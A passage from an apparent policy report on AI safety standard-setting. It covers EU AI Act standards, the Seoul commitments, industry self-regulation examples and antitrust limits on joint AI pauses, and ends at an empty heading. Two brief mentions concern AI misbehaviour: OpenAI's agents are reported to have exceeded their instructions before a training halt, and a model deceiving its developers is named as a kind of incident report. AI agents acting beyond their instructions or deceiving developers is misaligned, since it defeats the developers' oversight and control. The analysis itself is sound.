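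Farrell and Simcoe do not expect committees to choose standards at random, because firms might refuse to adopt the result or submit weak proposals in the hope of winning the draw. Giving neutral members a deciding vote would be easier to accept. A long argument doesn't guarantee a good standard, because it rewards whoever is most willing to wait. Small firms often need a standard more urgently than large ones, so large firms' proposals may win only because those firms can wait longer.

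A consortium can also reduce vested interest, for example by limiting what the winner may charge for its patents. If such limits raised the loser's payoff from 1 to 5, the average delay in the table would fall from 20 years to 2.3 under the same voting rule, and the better proposal would still win. AI developers could similarly agree that whoever supplies the testing software must give it to all of them free. Such rules need not discourage firms from improving their proposals. In the model, delay takes away much of the reward for a good proposal, so reducing it can make the effort more worthwhile even if the prize is smaller.

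Voting rules and delegation do not persuade a developer that wants no testing rule at all. Such a developer will accept a neutral party's choice only if refusing would leave it worse off.

### The European AI standards

The European Union's AI Act gave a standards committee an outside deadline of roughly this kind. The Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement, but leaves much of the technical detail to standards. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, companies that follow it can presume they meet the corresponding legal requirements. Without a standard, they have to show compliance some other way, which is harder and more expensive, according to the newsletter adamleonsmith.

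CEN and CENELEC, the two organisations that develop the standards, set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021. It answers to the national standards bodies, which vote on drafts written by experts from more than 20 countries. Many of these experts work for large or small companies, and others are researchers or represent consumers and non-profit groups, according to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation from the committee's secretariat. Because JTC 21 includes more than firms, its delays don't measure how long companies alone would need to agree.

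The European Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. (The newsletter gives the original date as August 2025.) The committee missed the deadline. In the second quarter of 2025, the Commission issued a new request with a deadline of August 2026, the month many of the high-risk duties were due to begin. Even if the committee had met the new deadline, companies would have had no time to apply the standards before they had to comply. By September 2025, the secretariat expected the first standards in the third or fourth quarter of 2026.

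### The rules change midway

At a joint meeting on 14–16 October 2025, CEN and CENELEC's technical boards asked JTC 21 to form a small drafting group of experts already active in the committee. The group would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the committee's working groups "for information and final comments" (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*).

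Each draft would then go to the enquiry, when the national bodies vote and anyone can comment. If the vote was positive, CEN and CENELEC would publish the standard without the usual second ballot, the Formal Vote. JTC 21 would start preparing the next version immediately after publication and deal with comments from the enquiry in that version. The boards wanted the standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026.

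The drafting group saves time through delegation, because a few experts settle the wording that a whole working group used to argue over. The national bodies keep their vote. Dropping the Formal Vote removes a final ballot that takes only weeks. It probably saves more time by letting the committee publish before its members have agreed on how to answer every comment.

This saving makes it harder to correct mistakes before publication. ISO and IEC also let a committee skip the last ballot, but only if it makes no technical changes after the main vote. Under the European measure, changes can wait until after publication. A national body that finds a mistake during the enquiry must either vote against the whole standard or accept the mistake until the next version.

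*Speed vs Safety* (2025), an account of the dispute by the law firm CMS, reports that several committee members warned that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. Critics argued that a smaller drafting group and shortened steps weakened the "core principle of consensus". Some of the committee's own drafters thought the faster process was likely to seriously harm standardisation.

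The boards replied that they had a duty to balance timely delivery with inclusiveness, transparency and consensus. They said they had consulted the groups that represent wider interests in European standardisation, that the working groups would still see each draft, and that the enquiry would remain open to everyone. They called the measures exceptional and temporary.

This reply addresses the worry about openness better than the worry about influence. Experts who help write a clause can insist on an answer to their objections, while those who comment on a nearly finished text depend on the drafting group to take them seriously, and after the enquiry they may have to wait for the next version. But the ordinary procedure had already missed one deadline, and CMS reported that consensus was especially difficult on trustworthiness, datasets and bias, the main subjects of the accelerated drafts.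 More months of the same procedure might have improved the drafts, or might only have prolonged the disagreement.

### One standard by December 2026

The first standard to support the Act was EN 18286, which covers the quality management systems that AI providers must have. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*, and announced its publication in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It became applicable on 14 October, when the Commission cited it in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert. ANEC, which represents consumers and had taken part in the work from the beginning, welcomed the result in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) as a stronger safeguard against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI.

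By December 2026, EN 18286 was the only standard from the Commission's request with a confirmed publication. At least two others were still drafts in July. One is part of the planned framework on trustworthiness and covers logging, the records that an AI system keeps of its own operation (the Slovenian edition of iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026) is dated 1 July). The other is iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026). Even if some of these were published late in the year, the boards' plan to have the whole set ready by then seems to have been too optimistic.

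The success of EN 18286 doesn't show that the small drafting group worked. When the boards announced the group, they expected the enquiry on EN 18286 to open within weeks, so it was probably not among the six drafts the group had to rescue. The fairest test of delegation would be how soon those six became standards and how much had to be corrected in their second versions.

Complaints about the process also continued, and on 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in how the standards organisations develop AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Openness matters more when the drafting group is small, because fewer experts are present when it settles the text.

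### The law waits for the committee

The EU also postponed its own deadline. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, is dated 8 July and came into force on 27 July, less than a week before many of the high-risk duties would have begun. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains that the delay gives time to put the standards and other support in place.

| High-risk AI systems | Original date | New date | Postponement |
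|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as employment, education and law enforcement | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Safety components of products under other EU laws | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

Companies now have more than 13 months between the citation of EN 18286 and the first of the new dates, which helps those that were waiting to learn what the law would require in practice. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* points out that the duties have not changed. But people whom AI systems assess for a job or a school place will wait longer for the law's protection, and they did not cause the delay.

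The postponement also gives companies that dislike the law's duties a reason to stall the next negotiation. When a law takes effect on a set date, with or without standards, companies are under pressure to finish them. Once lawmakers have moved that date because the standards were late, these companies can hope that another delay will bring another postponement. Nobody has shown that any firm in JTC 21 held out for this reason, but the incentive resembles the problem Farrell and Simcoe describe, in which a deadline has little force if everyone expects a fresh start after it.

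The EU could have avoided this by naming a fallback in advance. According to adamleonsmith, the Commission said in 2025 that it might offer "alternative solutions" if the standards were late, but it was unclear whether industry would accept them. A credible fallback would have served the same purpose as the neutral party in the model. Companies that disliked its likely content would have had a reason to reach agreement, even if they also disliked the Act.

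### Consensus and the other causes of delay

The secretariat's presentation gives three reasons for the slow progress. The standards were technically complex and the first of their kind, building consensus among so many interests took time, and many of the experts who joined had never drafted a standard. The newsletter adds that the standards bodies had limited resources and that the law called for standards on subjects with no established practice to write down. Neither source estimates how many months each cause added.

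The Commission made its request 14 months before the final Act appeared in the Official Journal, so the committee began writing standards for a law whose text could still change. The next table counts the months from each date to roughly separate the effect of the request's timing from other factors.

| Starting point | Months to the April 2025 deadline | Months to the adoption of EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
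| Commission's request, May 2023 | 23 | 38 |
| Publication of the Act, July 2024 | 9 | 24 |

EN 18286 took 24 months from the final text of the law, almost exactly the time the Commission had originally allowed. If the committee could do nothing useful before July 2024, the early request and its fixed deadline would account for nearly all of the standard's 15-month delay. That is an upper limit, because the committee existed before that date and knew much of what the law would contain. The other standards took longer, so more of their delay must have had other causes.

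The original deadline was also unusually short. The Commission estimates that a European standard takes six years on average and has proposed reducing this to four, according to the Romanian news site Gândul's *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an*. EN 18286 missed its deadline, but it took a little over three years from the first request, which is less than both the average and the proposed target.

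Complexity is harder to separate from conflict. Standards committees had worked on quality management long before anyone applied it to AI, while nobody had an established way to measure bias across so many kinds of system. The quality standard came first, as one would expect if complexity caused the delay. But a strict standard on bias may also require companies to collect new data or withdraw a product, which gives them more to argue about. The hardest subjects to write about were probably also among the most disputed, so the order in which the drafts progressed isn't enough to separate the two causes. Simcoe could separate them at the IETF only because each working group also wrote documents that nobody had much reason to dispute.

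A standard doesn't have to be complex to be delayed for a long time, either. The revision of the European cement standard has taken more than a decade, according to the newsletter. Late standards also delayed EU cybersecurity rules for radio equipment, and nearly all manufacturers had to plan for expensive outside assessments until the standards arrived in 2025.

A single organisation writing the AI standards would still have had to wait for the final law, and would still have had no established way to measure bias. But it would not have needed agreement from delegates in more than 20 countries, and it could have hired experienced drafters instead of teaching volunteers. Changing the voting rule can reduce only the delay that comes from disagreement. To address drafters' inexperience, the secretariat asked the national bodies to give newly appointed experts more support and to send in better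 comments, neither of which takes away anyone's vote.

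## How the need for agreement changes what is promised

A committee can agree faster by promising less. Suppose five firms are negotiating a safety rule whose strictness can range from 0 to 10, and the strictest levels they would accept are 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. If all five must agree, the rule can be no stricter than 2, because the most reluctant firm would reject anything higher. If four votes are enough, the level can rise to 4, and if three are enough, it can rise to 5. But a firm that loses the vote may leave a voluntary body, so a stricter rule may cover fewer firms. The table shows each level multiplied by the number of firms that would accept it.

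| Votes needed | Strictest level that can pass | Firms covered if outvoted firms leave | Level times firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five of five | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Four of five | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Three of five | 5 | 3 | 15 |

On this measure, a stricter rule is worth the loss of one firm, but not two. If the outvoted firms stayed and complied, the majority rule would score 25 and unanimity would still score 10. A firm with a limit of 4 may accept 5 if membership brings it something else, such as cheaper insurance, so a consortium that offers more benefits can set stricter rules.

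The product is a crude measure. It counts a firm that leaves as doing nothing, although the firm with a limit of 2 might keep to level 2 on its own. It weights every firm equally, but if the most reluctant firm had more than half the market, a rule at level 2 that covered everyone would beat a rule at level 4 without that firm. It also treats each step up as equally useful. If an attacker can go to the least careful supplier, a low standard that all five firms follow may protect people better than a higher one that the fifth ignores.

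The product also leaves out time. A rule that scores 10 and starts after six months accumulates 45 points over five years, while one that scores 16 and starts after three years accumulates 32. Over ten years, the stricter rule leads by 112 to 95. A quick, weak agreement is most useful when the danger is close, provided it doesn't stop the firms from agreeing on something stricter later.

### How a text becomes weaker

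Committees can reach agreement by lowering a numerical threshold or asking for a test that everyone already passes. The American Petroleum Institute, a trade association that works by consensus, wrote many of the oil industry's safety standards. One industry representative told the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which investigated the 2010 spill in the Gulf of Mexico, that these standards increasingly expressed the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost all operators could readily achieve. The US government had adopted many of the institute's standards as regulations, so weak standards also made the law weaker.

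The need for agreement was probably only one cause of the lenient standards. The institute was also the industry's main lobbyist and regularly opposed safety rules that would raise costs. An association with that role might write lenient standards even if its members agreed about everything.

Vague wording lets firms sign a text without settling their disagreement. The five firms could all promise "adequate testing" while one plans to test at level 2 and another at level 9. Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, observe that members of standards bodies commonly promise to license patents on "reasonable" and "non-discriminatory" terms, and that the agreements usually leave both words undefined. The disagreement can return when somebody has to apply the text, perhaps in court. But a vague term can be sensible when the technology is changing and any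 number would soon be out of date.

A committee can also require a procedure instead of a result. It might require each developer to have a testing policy without saying which tests a model must pass. This suits a new field where nobody knows the right threshold, and an auditor can easily check that the policy exists. But a firm can comply by adopting a policy that changes very little, so the requirement's value depends largely on whether anyone examines what the policy achieves.

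### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that leading AI companies had agreed to the same safety promises. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Every member of the Frontier Model Forum signed.

The law firm Freshfields summarised the terms in *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. Each company would publish a safety framework explaining how it measured its models' risks and at what thresholds the company would deem unmitigated risks "intolerable". If the company could not keep risks below those thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model. Companies had to release the details before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

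The words "by it" in Freshfields' summary mean that each company decides how much danger is too much, so a promise not to release a dangerous model is less of a duty to reach a result than it sounds. If two companies got the same worrying test result, one could release its model and the other could withhold it, and both would have kept their promise. In the five-firm example, all five could sign on the first day, each with its own number.

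Such a pledge can still be useful, because a company that would never accept a rival's threshold may be willing to publish its own. Customers and governments can then compare companies' thresholds, and later negotiators have a starting point. The Frontier Model Forum said in 2024 that it wanted to develop a shared understanding of what the frameworks should have in common.

It is hard to tell how far the signatories had complied by 2026. Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, but even one with very permissive thresholds would meet that duty. The company largely judges for itself whether it has stayed below its thresholds, using tests it runs and limits it can revise. OpenAI's halt to training in September 2026 resembles what the signatories pledged to do, but it came after the company's agents had exceeded their instructions. The halt doesn't show whether OpenAI had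 kept risks below its own thresholds until then, and no outside body is appointed under the commitments to decide.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry has been making this kind of promise for much longer. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Nash points out that trade associations have imposed environmental codes mainly in industries that the public distrusts. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose roughly 180 members made most of the industry's output in the United States, adopted one called Responsible Care in October 1989.

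Every member of the association had to take part in the programme. It had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them, but it set no level of emissions. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying by how much. A company could comply by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year and did not need an outsider to verify the assessment. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but expelled nobody for this during the programme's first decade.

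King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) tested whether members became cleaner faster than other chemical firms. It used the annual reports on toxic releases that American factories must file with the government, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

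King and Lenox added up each plant's releases of 246 chemicals and weighted them by toxicity. They based the weights on the size of spill that legally requires emergency action, which is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol. A pound of arsenic therefore counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. Big plants and plants in dirty sectors release more, so they compared each plant with others like it:

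relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions predicted from the plant's size, sector and year.

Each firm's score was the average of its plants' standardized results, with larger plants given more weight. A firm counted as improving if its score fell from one year to the next.

Members of Responsible Care started out dirtier than other firms of similar size in the same sectors, and in the main analysis they then improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox compared firms with themselves over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but this method can detect an effect only from firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. The evidence that Responsible Care slowed its members' improvement is therefore weak, but King and Lenox found no sign in either analysis that it sped up that improvement.

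The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, firms outside the programme improved faster than before, while members continued at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by drawing attention to firms that had not joined. Lenox later attributed the overall improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

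The study may have made members look dirtier than they were, if they reported their releases more carefully than other firms. Its models explained only a small part of the variation in improvement, partly because emissions often fall suddenly when a plant installs new equipment. Emissions are also only one subject of the codes, so members may have made more progress on accidents or transport.

The study also cannot show that the need for agreement caused the weak result. Responsible Care had flexible duties, but it also lacked outside checks and penalties, and either could explain why members did no better. King and Lenox mostly blame the lack of sanctions. A firm could join for the reputation and do little, and membership made it harder for outsiders to distinguish it from a careful firm. A numerical target might have failed in the same way if nobody had checked whether firms met it.

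The association later strengthened the programme. By 2002 it had replaced the codes with a management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, an industry representative told the Duke Chronicle. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, from the Tuck School of Business, King writes that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with contributing directly to the reform. The weak first agreement did not prevent a stronger one, but members took more than ten years to reach it, and public criticism helped.

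### Choosing a lenient certifier

Firms that want approval for a weak rule can avoid a strict body and take their proposal to a more lenient one, but an easy approval may not convince anyone. Lerner and Tirole analyse this trade-off in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*. A tougher certifier is less likely to approve a proposal, but users are more likely to adopt one that it has approved.

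A simplified version of their model shows how the choice works. Adopting a new testing scheme is worth a + b to its users, compared with zero for doing without it. Everyone knows a. Only the certifier can discover b, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. The scheme's sponsor earns 1 if users adopt it. The certifier gives the sponsor's profit a weight of α, so a higher α means a more lenient certifier, and it approves the scheme if

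a + b + α ≥ 0.

Users know how lenient the certifier is. After an approval, they expect b to be (1 − a − α)/2, halfway between the lowest value the certifier would accept and 1. They adopt the scheme only if a plus this expected value is at least zero, which requires α to be no higher than 1 + a. The sponsor therefore picks the most lenient certifier whose approval will still persuade users to adopt the scheme.

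| Known value (a) | Most lenient certifier users believe (α) | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.8 | 80% |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| −0.8 | 0.2 | 20% |

Sponsors of strong proposals can therefore use a friendly certifier, while sponsors of weak ones need a tough certifier to be believed. A sponsor can also make a weak proposal more attractive with concessions, such as free patent licences. Chiao and colleagues tested these predictions on nearly 60 standards bodies and found that bodies friendlier to sponsors demanded fewer concessions. Friendlier bodies were also more common in mature fields, and the researchers treat maturity as a sign of attractive technology. These are correlations between the rules of organisations, so they do not show how any one firm chose.

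The same reasoning may explain why firms that want others to trust their proposals go to slow committees at all. Chiao and colleagues note that traditional standards bodies are often slow, but that people tend to find their approval more convincing than that of a small group of sponsors.

For safety rules, this pressure towards tough certifiers may be missing. In the model, the people who decide whether to adopt a scheme also suffer if it is bad. But a company that buys an AI model or a chemical may not suffer from an accident that hurts strangers, and it may prefer the product with cheaper and quicker checks. The pressure also depends on buyers knowing which certifiers are lenient. If they treat every safety label alike, a firm has little reason to choose a demanding certifier.

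### Two codes for made-to-order genes

Gene synthesis companies make DNA to a customer's specification. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* ordered a segment of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a London flat, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). A single segment is generally harmless, but a skilled person might rebuild a virus from such segments. Most companies already compared orders with the DNA of known pathogens, and most had a person look into any match, but they had no common rule.

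By 2009 two codes of conduct for screening gene orders were competing, both described in *Gene-makers put forward security standards* (Lok). The International Association of Synthetic Biology (IASB), a group of five companies based in Heidelberg, had worked on its code for a year and a half. It finished the text that November at a meeting in Massachusetts with other companies, US officials and academics. The IASB code required a molecular biologist or similar expert to assess every match found by the automated screen. If the match was real, the company could fill the order only after people had verified that the customer was legitimate. Earlier that year, two companies, DNA2.0 and Geneart, had proposed a code that included only the automated screen. Their code would have saved companies labour and time on each order, but left no person to decide whether a match was a false alarm.

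Some participants at the meeting wanted companies to work out what a suspicious gene does, which would help show how dangerous it is. The participants could not agree, so even the stricter code let each company decide whether to do this. John Mulligan of Blue Heron Biotechnology told Lok that it was hard to get competing companies to agree on anything, but he expected them to end up with the same practices even if they signed different documents.

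He was largely right. Later in 2009, five major suppliers formed another body, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, and published a joint protocol that went further than an automated screen alone because it covered customers as well as genes. Each member would check the complete sequence of every gene order against a database of regulated pathogens that the consortium developed, according to ATUM's *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*. The consortium updated the protocol in 2017. SynBioBeta's *International Gene Synthesis Consortium Updates Screening Protocols for Synthetic DNA Products* (2018) reports that the new version covered evaluating sequences, vetting customers and handling data.

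Several factors may explain why the less demanding code did not become the industry's rule. Many companies already had people checking matches, so the stricter code required little change from them. Geneart said that its practice was close to the IASB code. The US government was also about to publish its own guidelines, which an official at the meeting said were similar to the IASB code. A few weeks later, the government recommended screening both the sequence and the customer for every order of double-stranded DNA of at least 200 base pairs (the units of a DNA sequence). A company that adopted only the automated screen would not have met this recommendation.

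This comparison of texts doesn't show how many dangerous orders the companies refused. The protocol was also voluntary, so a customer one company turned away could try a supplier that had not joined.

### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

Joint decisions can be quick and still lead to strict oversight. In March 1979, part of the reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. By December, American nuclear operators had created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise safety standards at all their plants. The National Commission on the BP spill later studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry.

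INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A team of about 20 people spent two weeks at the site and several more on preparation and review. Some were permanent staff. Others were on loan from the industry and could not come from the utility being inspected. INPO discouraged box-ticking and looked at how people worked as well as at the equipment. Its duties were therefore often about process, like those of Responsible Care, but its inspectors checked on site whether the process worked.

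INPO gave each site a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, its president met privately with the heads of all 26 utilities and told them every site's grade. The head of a company with a 4 had to explain it on the spot, and a 5 meant shutting the plant down. One chief executive said this got "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer". Other utilities might offer to lend that company staff.

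Enforcement took INPO much longer than its founding did. It set up its own inspection process a few years after it opened. In December 1984 its inspectors began to report serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including workers sleeping on the job. The plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not satisfy the inspectors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, eventually ordered a shutdown, and an industry panel convened by INPO condemned the company's recovery plan. Several executives lost their jobs in 1988, and the industry then took INPO's power seriously, almost nine years after its founding.

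Several conditions made strict rules acceptable to the operators. An accident at one plant would hurt them all, as Three Mile Island had shown. Federal law also makes reactor owners share the cost of compensation if the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance. The operators insured their plants against damage through a mutual insurer, which charged lower premiums to sites with good INPO grades. An operator that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and might have lost its coverage.

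INPO's advice had more force because the regulator, the NRC, could close a plant. INPO kept its grades from the public, but it told the NRC about serious problems. King and Lenox also point out that government regulation limited economic competition between the operators. A utility could lend its best engineers to a struggling plant without helping that plant take its customers. AI developers compete for the same customers, so they would be more likely to lose customers by giving similar help.

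In the five-firm example, such conditions raise the limits of the most reluctant firms. If shared liability raised every limit below 6 to 6, the firms could agree unanimously on level 6 and score 30, three times the original result. Unanimity produces a weak rule when one member wants one, and the operators had given every member a financial reason not to want one.

Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after the accident and more than 90% by the late 2000s. Emergency shutdowns also became much rarer. It is hard to tell how much of this improvement is due to INPO, because all the operators belonged to it, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the NRC and better equipment may also have contributed. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has at times criticised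 INPO's inspections as too lenient and asked whether an industry-funded body can be impartial. The grades are secret, which helped executives speak frankly but also makes that criticism hard to check.

Electric utilities had less success with a voluntary plan for coal ash, the toxic waste from coal-fired power stations. After political opposition blocked federal and state rules, the utilities relied on an industry group's "Action Plan", and the Environmental Protection Agency stepped back. In 2008 an earthen dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. Regulation might not have prevented the failure, but no regulator like the NRC backed the plan.

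## Competition law as a cost of deciding jointly

AI developers compete with one another far more than the nuclear operators did, and courts are suspicious of agreements between competitors, even agreements about safety. OpenAI could halt its own training in September 2026 without this legal risk. If it had agreed with Anthropic and Google that all three would halt, a court might have found the agreement illegal, even though each could lawfully have stopped alone.

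### Why an agreement changes the law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". It does not apply to a company that decides alone, because that company has made no agreement. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that courts have refused to find a conspiracy merely because rivals watch one another and adjust. One developer can therefore adopt a safeguard and others can copy it with little legal risk. If a consortium reaches the same result by a vote, its members have made an agreement that is open to legal challenge.

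Holland & Knight's guide *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that the Supreme Court reads the Sherman Act as prohibiting only unreasonable restraints of trade, because almost any contract restrains trade in some way. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, as illegal in themselves ("per se"), whatever the reasons for them. Felstead says even a minimum price meant to pay for safety research could fall into this group. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms.

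Agreements to limit output normally belong to the first group, which is a problem for an agreed pause in AI development. The table, based mainly on Felstead's analysis, shows how courts would probably treat several joint steps.

| Joint step | Likely treatment | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Testing each other's models | Rule of reason, probably lawful | Access to unreleased models can reveal a rival's plans |
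| Sharing reports of accidents and attacks | Rule of reason, probably lawful | Reports may include prices or release dates |
| Hiring the same auditor, whose findings trigger pauses at every firm | Uncertain | One firm's failed test halts another firm's work |
| Agreeing directly to pause | May be illegal in itself | Competitors limit what they produce |
| Pausing because a statute requires it | Lawful | A legislature has to pass the statute |

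The last three rows come from a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under it, if a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it, other developers pause similar models, and work resumes once the models meet safety thresholds. To make such a pause credible, the developers need firm commitments, a duty to notify one another, inspections and a penalty for cheating. But Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that these features would also prove to a court that an agreement existed.

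The six developers' thirty-day testing rule is harder to classify under competition law. The shared test resembles an ordinary safety standard, but the waiting period keeps products off the market for a month. The developers could lower their legal risk by agreeing only on the test and letting each firm choose its release date. That would remove the waiting period that gives testers time to work, so competition law can weaken a joint agreement much as a reluctant member can.

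### Safety as a defence

An agreement among competitors may be illegal even if its purpose is safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good for the public, so the engineers could not defend their ban by arguing that competition was bad for their industry.

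AI developers could try to argue that their case is different. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to limits on output because a sports league can't exist unless its teams agree on rules. Felstead thinks developers who used an independent auditor and objective tests could make a similar argument. A court might also be more lenient because an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing from the companies. But the comparison with sport is weak because AI models, unlike football matches, can exist without an agreement among competitors.

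Reassurance from the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce the Sherman Act, removes only part of the legal risk for companies. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also sue, and a private plaintiff who wins can receive three times the actual damages.

### Protection for joint research and standards

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 offers partial protection. It requires courts to judge qualifying joint ventures, and standards organisations while they develop standards, under the rule of reason. Those that notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission can limit any damages to the actual loss, and defendants that win may recover their legal fees.

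The limit on damages can decide whether a firm takes part. Suppose a developer sees a 5% chance that a court will find a joint testing scheme illegal, with actual damages of $400 million. Its expected loss is $60 million if damages are tripled and $20 million if they are not. If the scheme is worth $30 million to the developer, it will join only with the Act's protection, even if the scheme would be worth far more to the public.

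Joint work on test methods probably qualifies, since the Act covers experiments, testing models and exchanging research information. It does not cover agreements that restrict how a member markets or provides its products, so a joint pause would probably fall outside it. Felstead suggests amending the Act to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, end after a set time and are open to review. The Act also refers to people "making or performing a contract", which might exclude less formal cooperation.

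Companies that share information about cyberattacks have stronger protection, because the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts them from antitrust law when they exchange threat indicators and defensive measures for cybersecurity. The exemption might cover a report that hackers had used an AI model to break into a bank, but it might not cover one about a model that deceived its own developers. A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would let AI companies share information about loss of control and biological threats as well. By September 2026, lawmakers had reportedly added it to the annual defense bill, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. As described there, the bill covers information sharing, so it would not make an agreed pause lawful.

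European Union law also allows joint research. According to a 2023 regulation that Felstead quotes, research cooperation is expected to bring the most progress when the partners contribute complementary skills or assets. Joint testing fits this description well because each developer knows different ways in which models fail. The regulation is a poor fit for a pause, however, since it lists faster launches of new products among the benefits to consumers.

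### The withdrawn guidelines

For more than two decades, companies could also consult guidelines that the two American agencies issued in April 2000. The guidelines set out "safety zones" in which the agencies presumed that a collaboration was lawful, including one for firms with a combined market share of no more than 20% and another for joint research if at least three other independent groups could do similar work.

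The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. Their reasons included newer case law and the guidelines' failure to address technologies such as AI, according to *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission Regarding Guidance*, from the technology policy think tank ITIF. The American Action Forum, another think tank, reports that the agencies advised companies to review the statutes and cases themselves. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, voted against the withdrawal. Later, as FTC chair, he said the withdrawal had "left millions of businesses in the dark", according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's newsletter, *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026).

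On 23 February 2026, the agencies opened a joint inquiry into new guidelines. The comment period closed in May, and the agencies had published no replacement guidelines by July, according to *The “Safety” Cartel* by the blogger aicentral. There was still no sign of them on 17 November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether safety cooperation among AI firms needed clearer guidance. A consortium that decided in December 2024 to wait for new guidelines would apparently still have been waiting 23 months later.

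The old guidelines would have given the leading AI developers little certainty, however. Felstead doubts that the labs could have used the safety zones, because of their market-share limits and their requirement for rival research groups. ITIF notes that the guidelines expressly excluded standard setting, so a standards committee lost little when the agencies withdrew them. The more useful part for AI developers was a general promise to apply the rule of reason to restrictions that a beneficial joint project reasonably needed.

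In 2023, the Justice Department withdrew a separate safe harbour for exchanging information, which would also have suited safety work poorly. It covered only data that was more than three months old and combined from at least five firms so that nobody could identify the source. Developers need to hear about a new attack within days, and they may need to know which model it worked on.

### How the law slows a consortium

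Lawyers advise AI companies to define a joint project narrowly, limit exchanges of commercially sensitive information and keep making their own decisions (Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*). Following this advice takes time, because somebody has to check agendas before meetings and drafts after them, and stop any discussion that strays into release dates. Under a similar restriction, members of the ultra-wideband group could not discuss the price of patent licences.

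If antitrust checks lengthen each firm's average review from two weeks to three, the average wait for all six developers rises from 4.9 weeks to more than seven. Over three drafts, the checks add about seven weeks. That is short compared with the years that firms can spend holding out, but firms may do more damage by avoiding a topic because of antitrust concerns. For example, a testing body needs to know roughly when new models will arrive so that it can have staff and computers ready, but release dates are among the facts that competitors are least free to share.

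The members could give their release dates to the consortium's staff in confidence, but this doesn't remove all the legal risk. In a case about frozen potato producers, the Justice Department told the court in February 2026 that competitors may be acting together when they share information and expect the same in return, even if a third party handles the exchange. It has also argued that sharing information can break the law without any agreement on prices. These arguments concern commercial data, so they matter more for release schedules than for accident reports.

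### Documented and asserted delay

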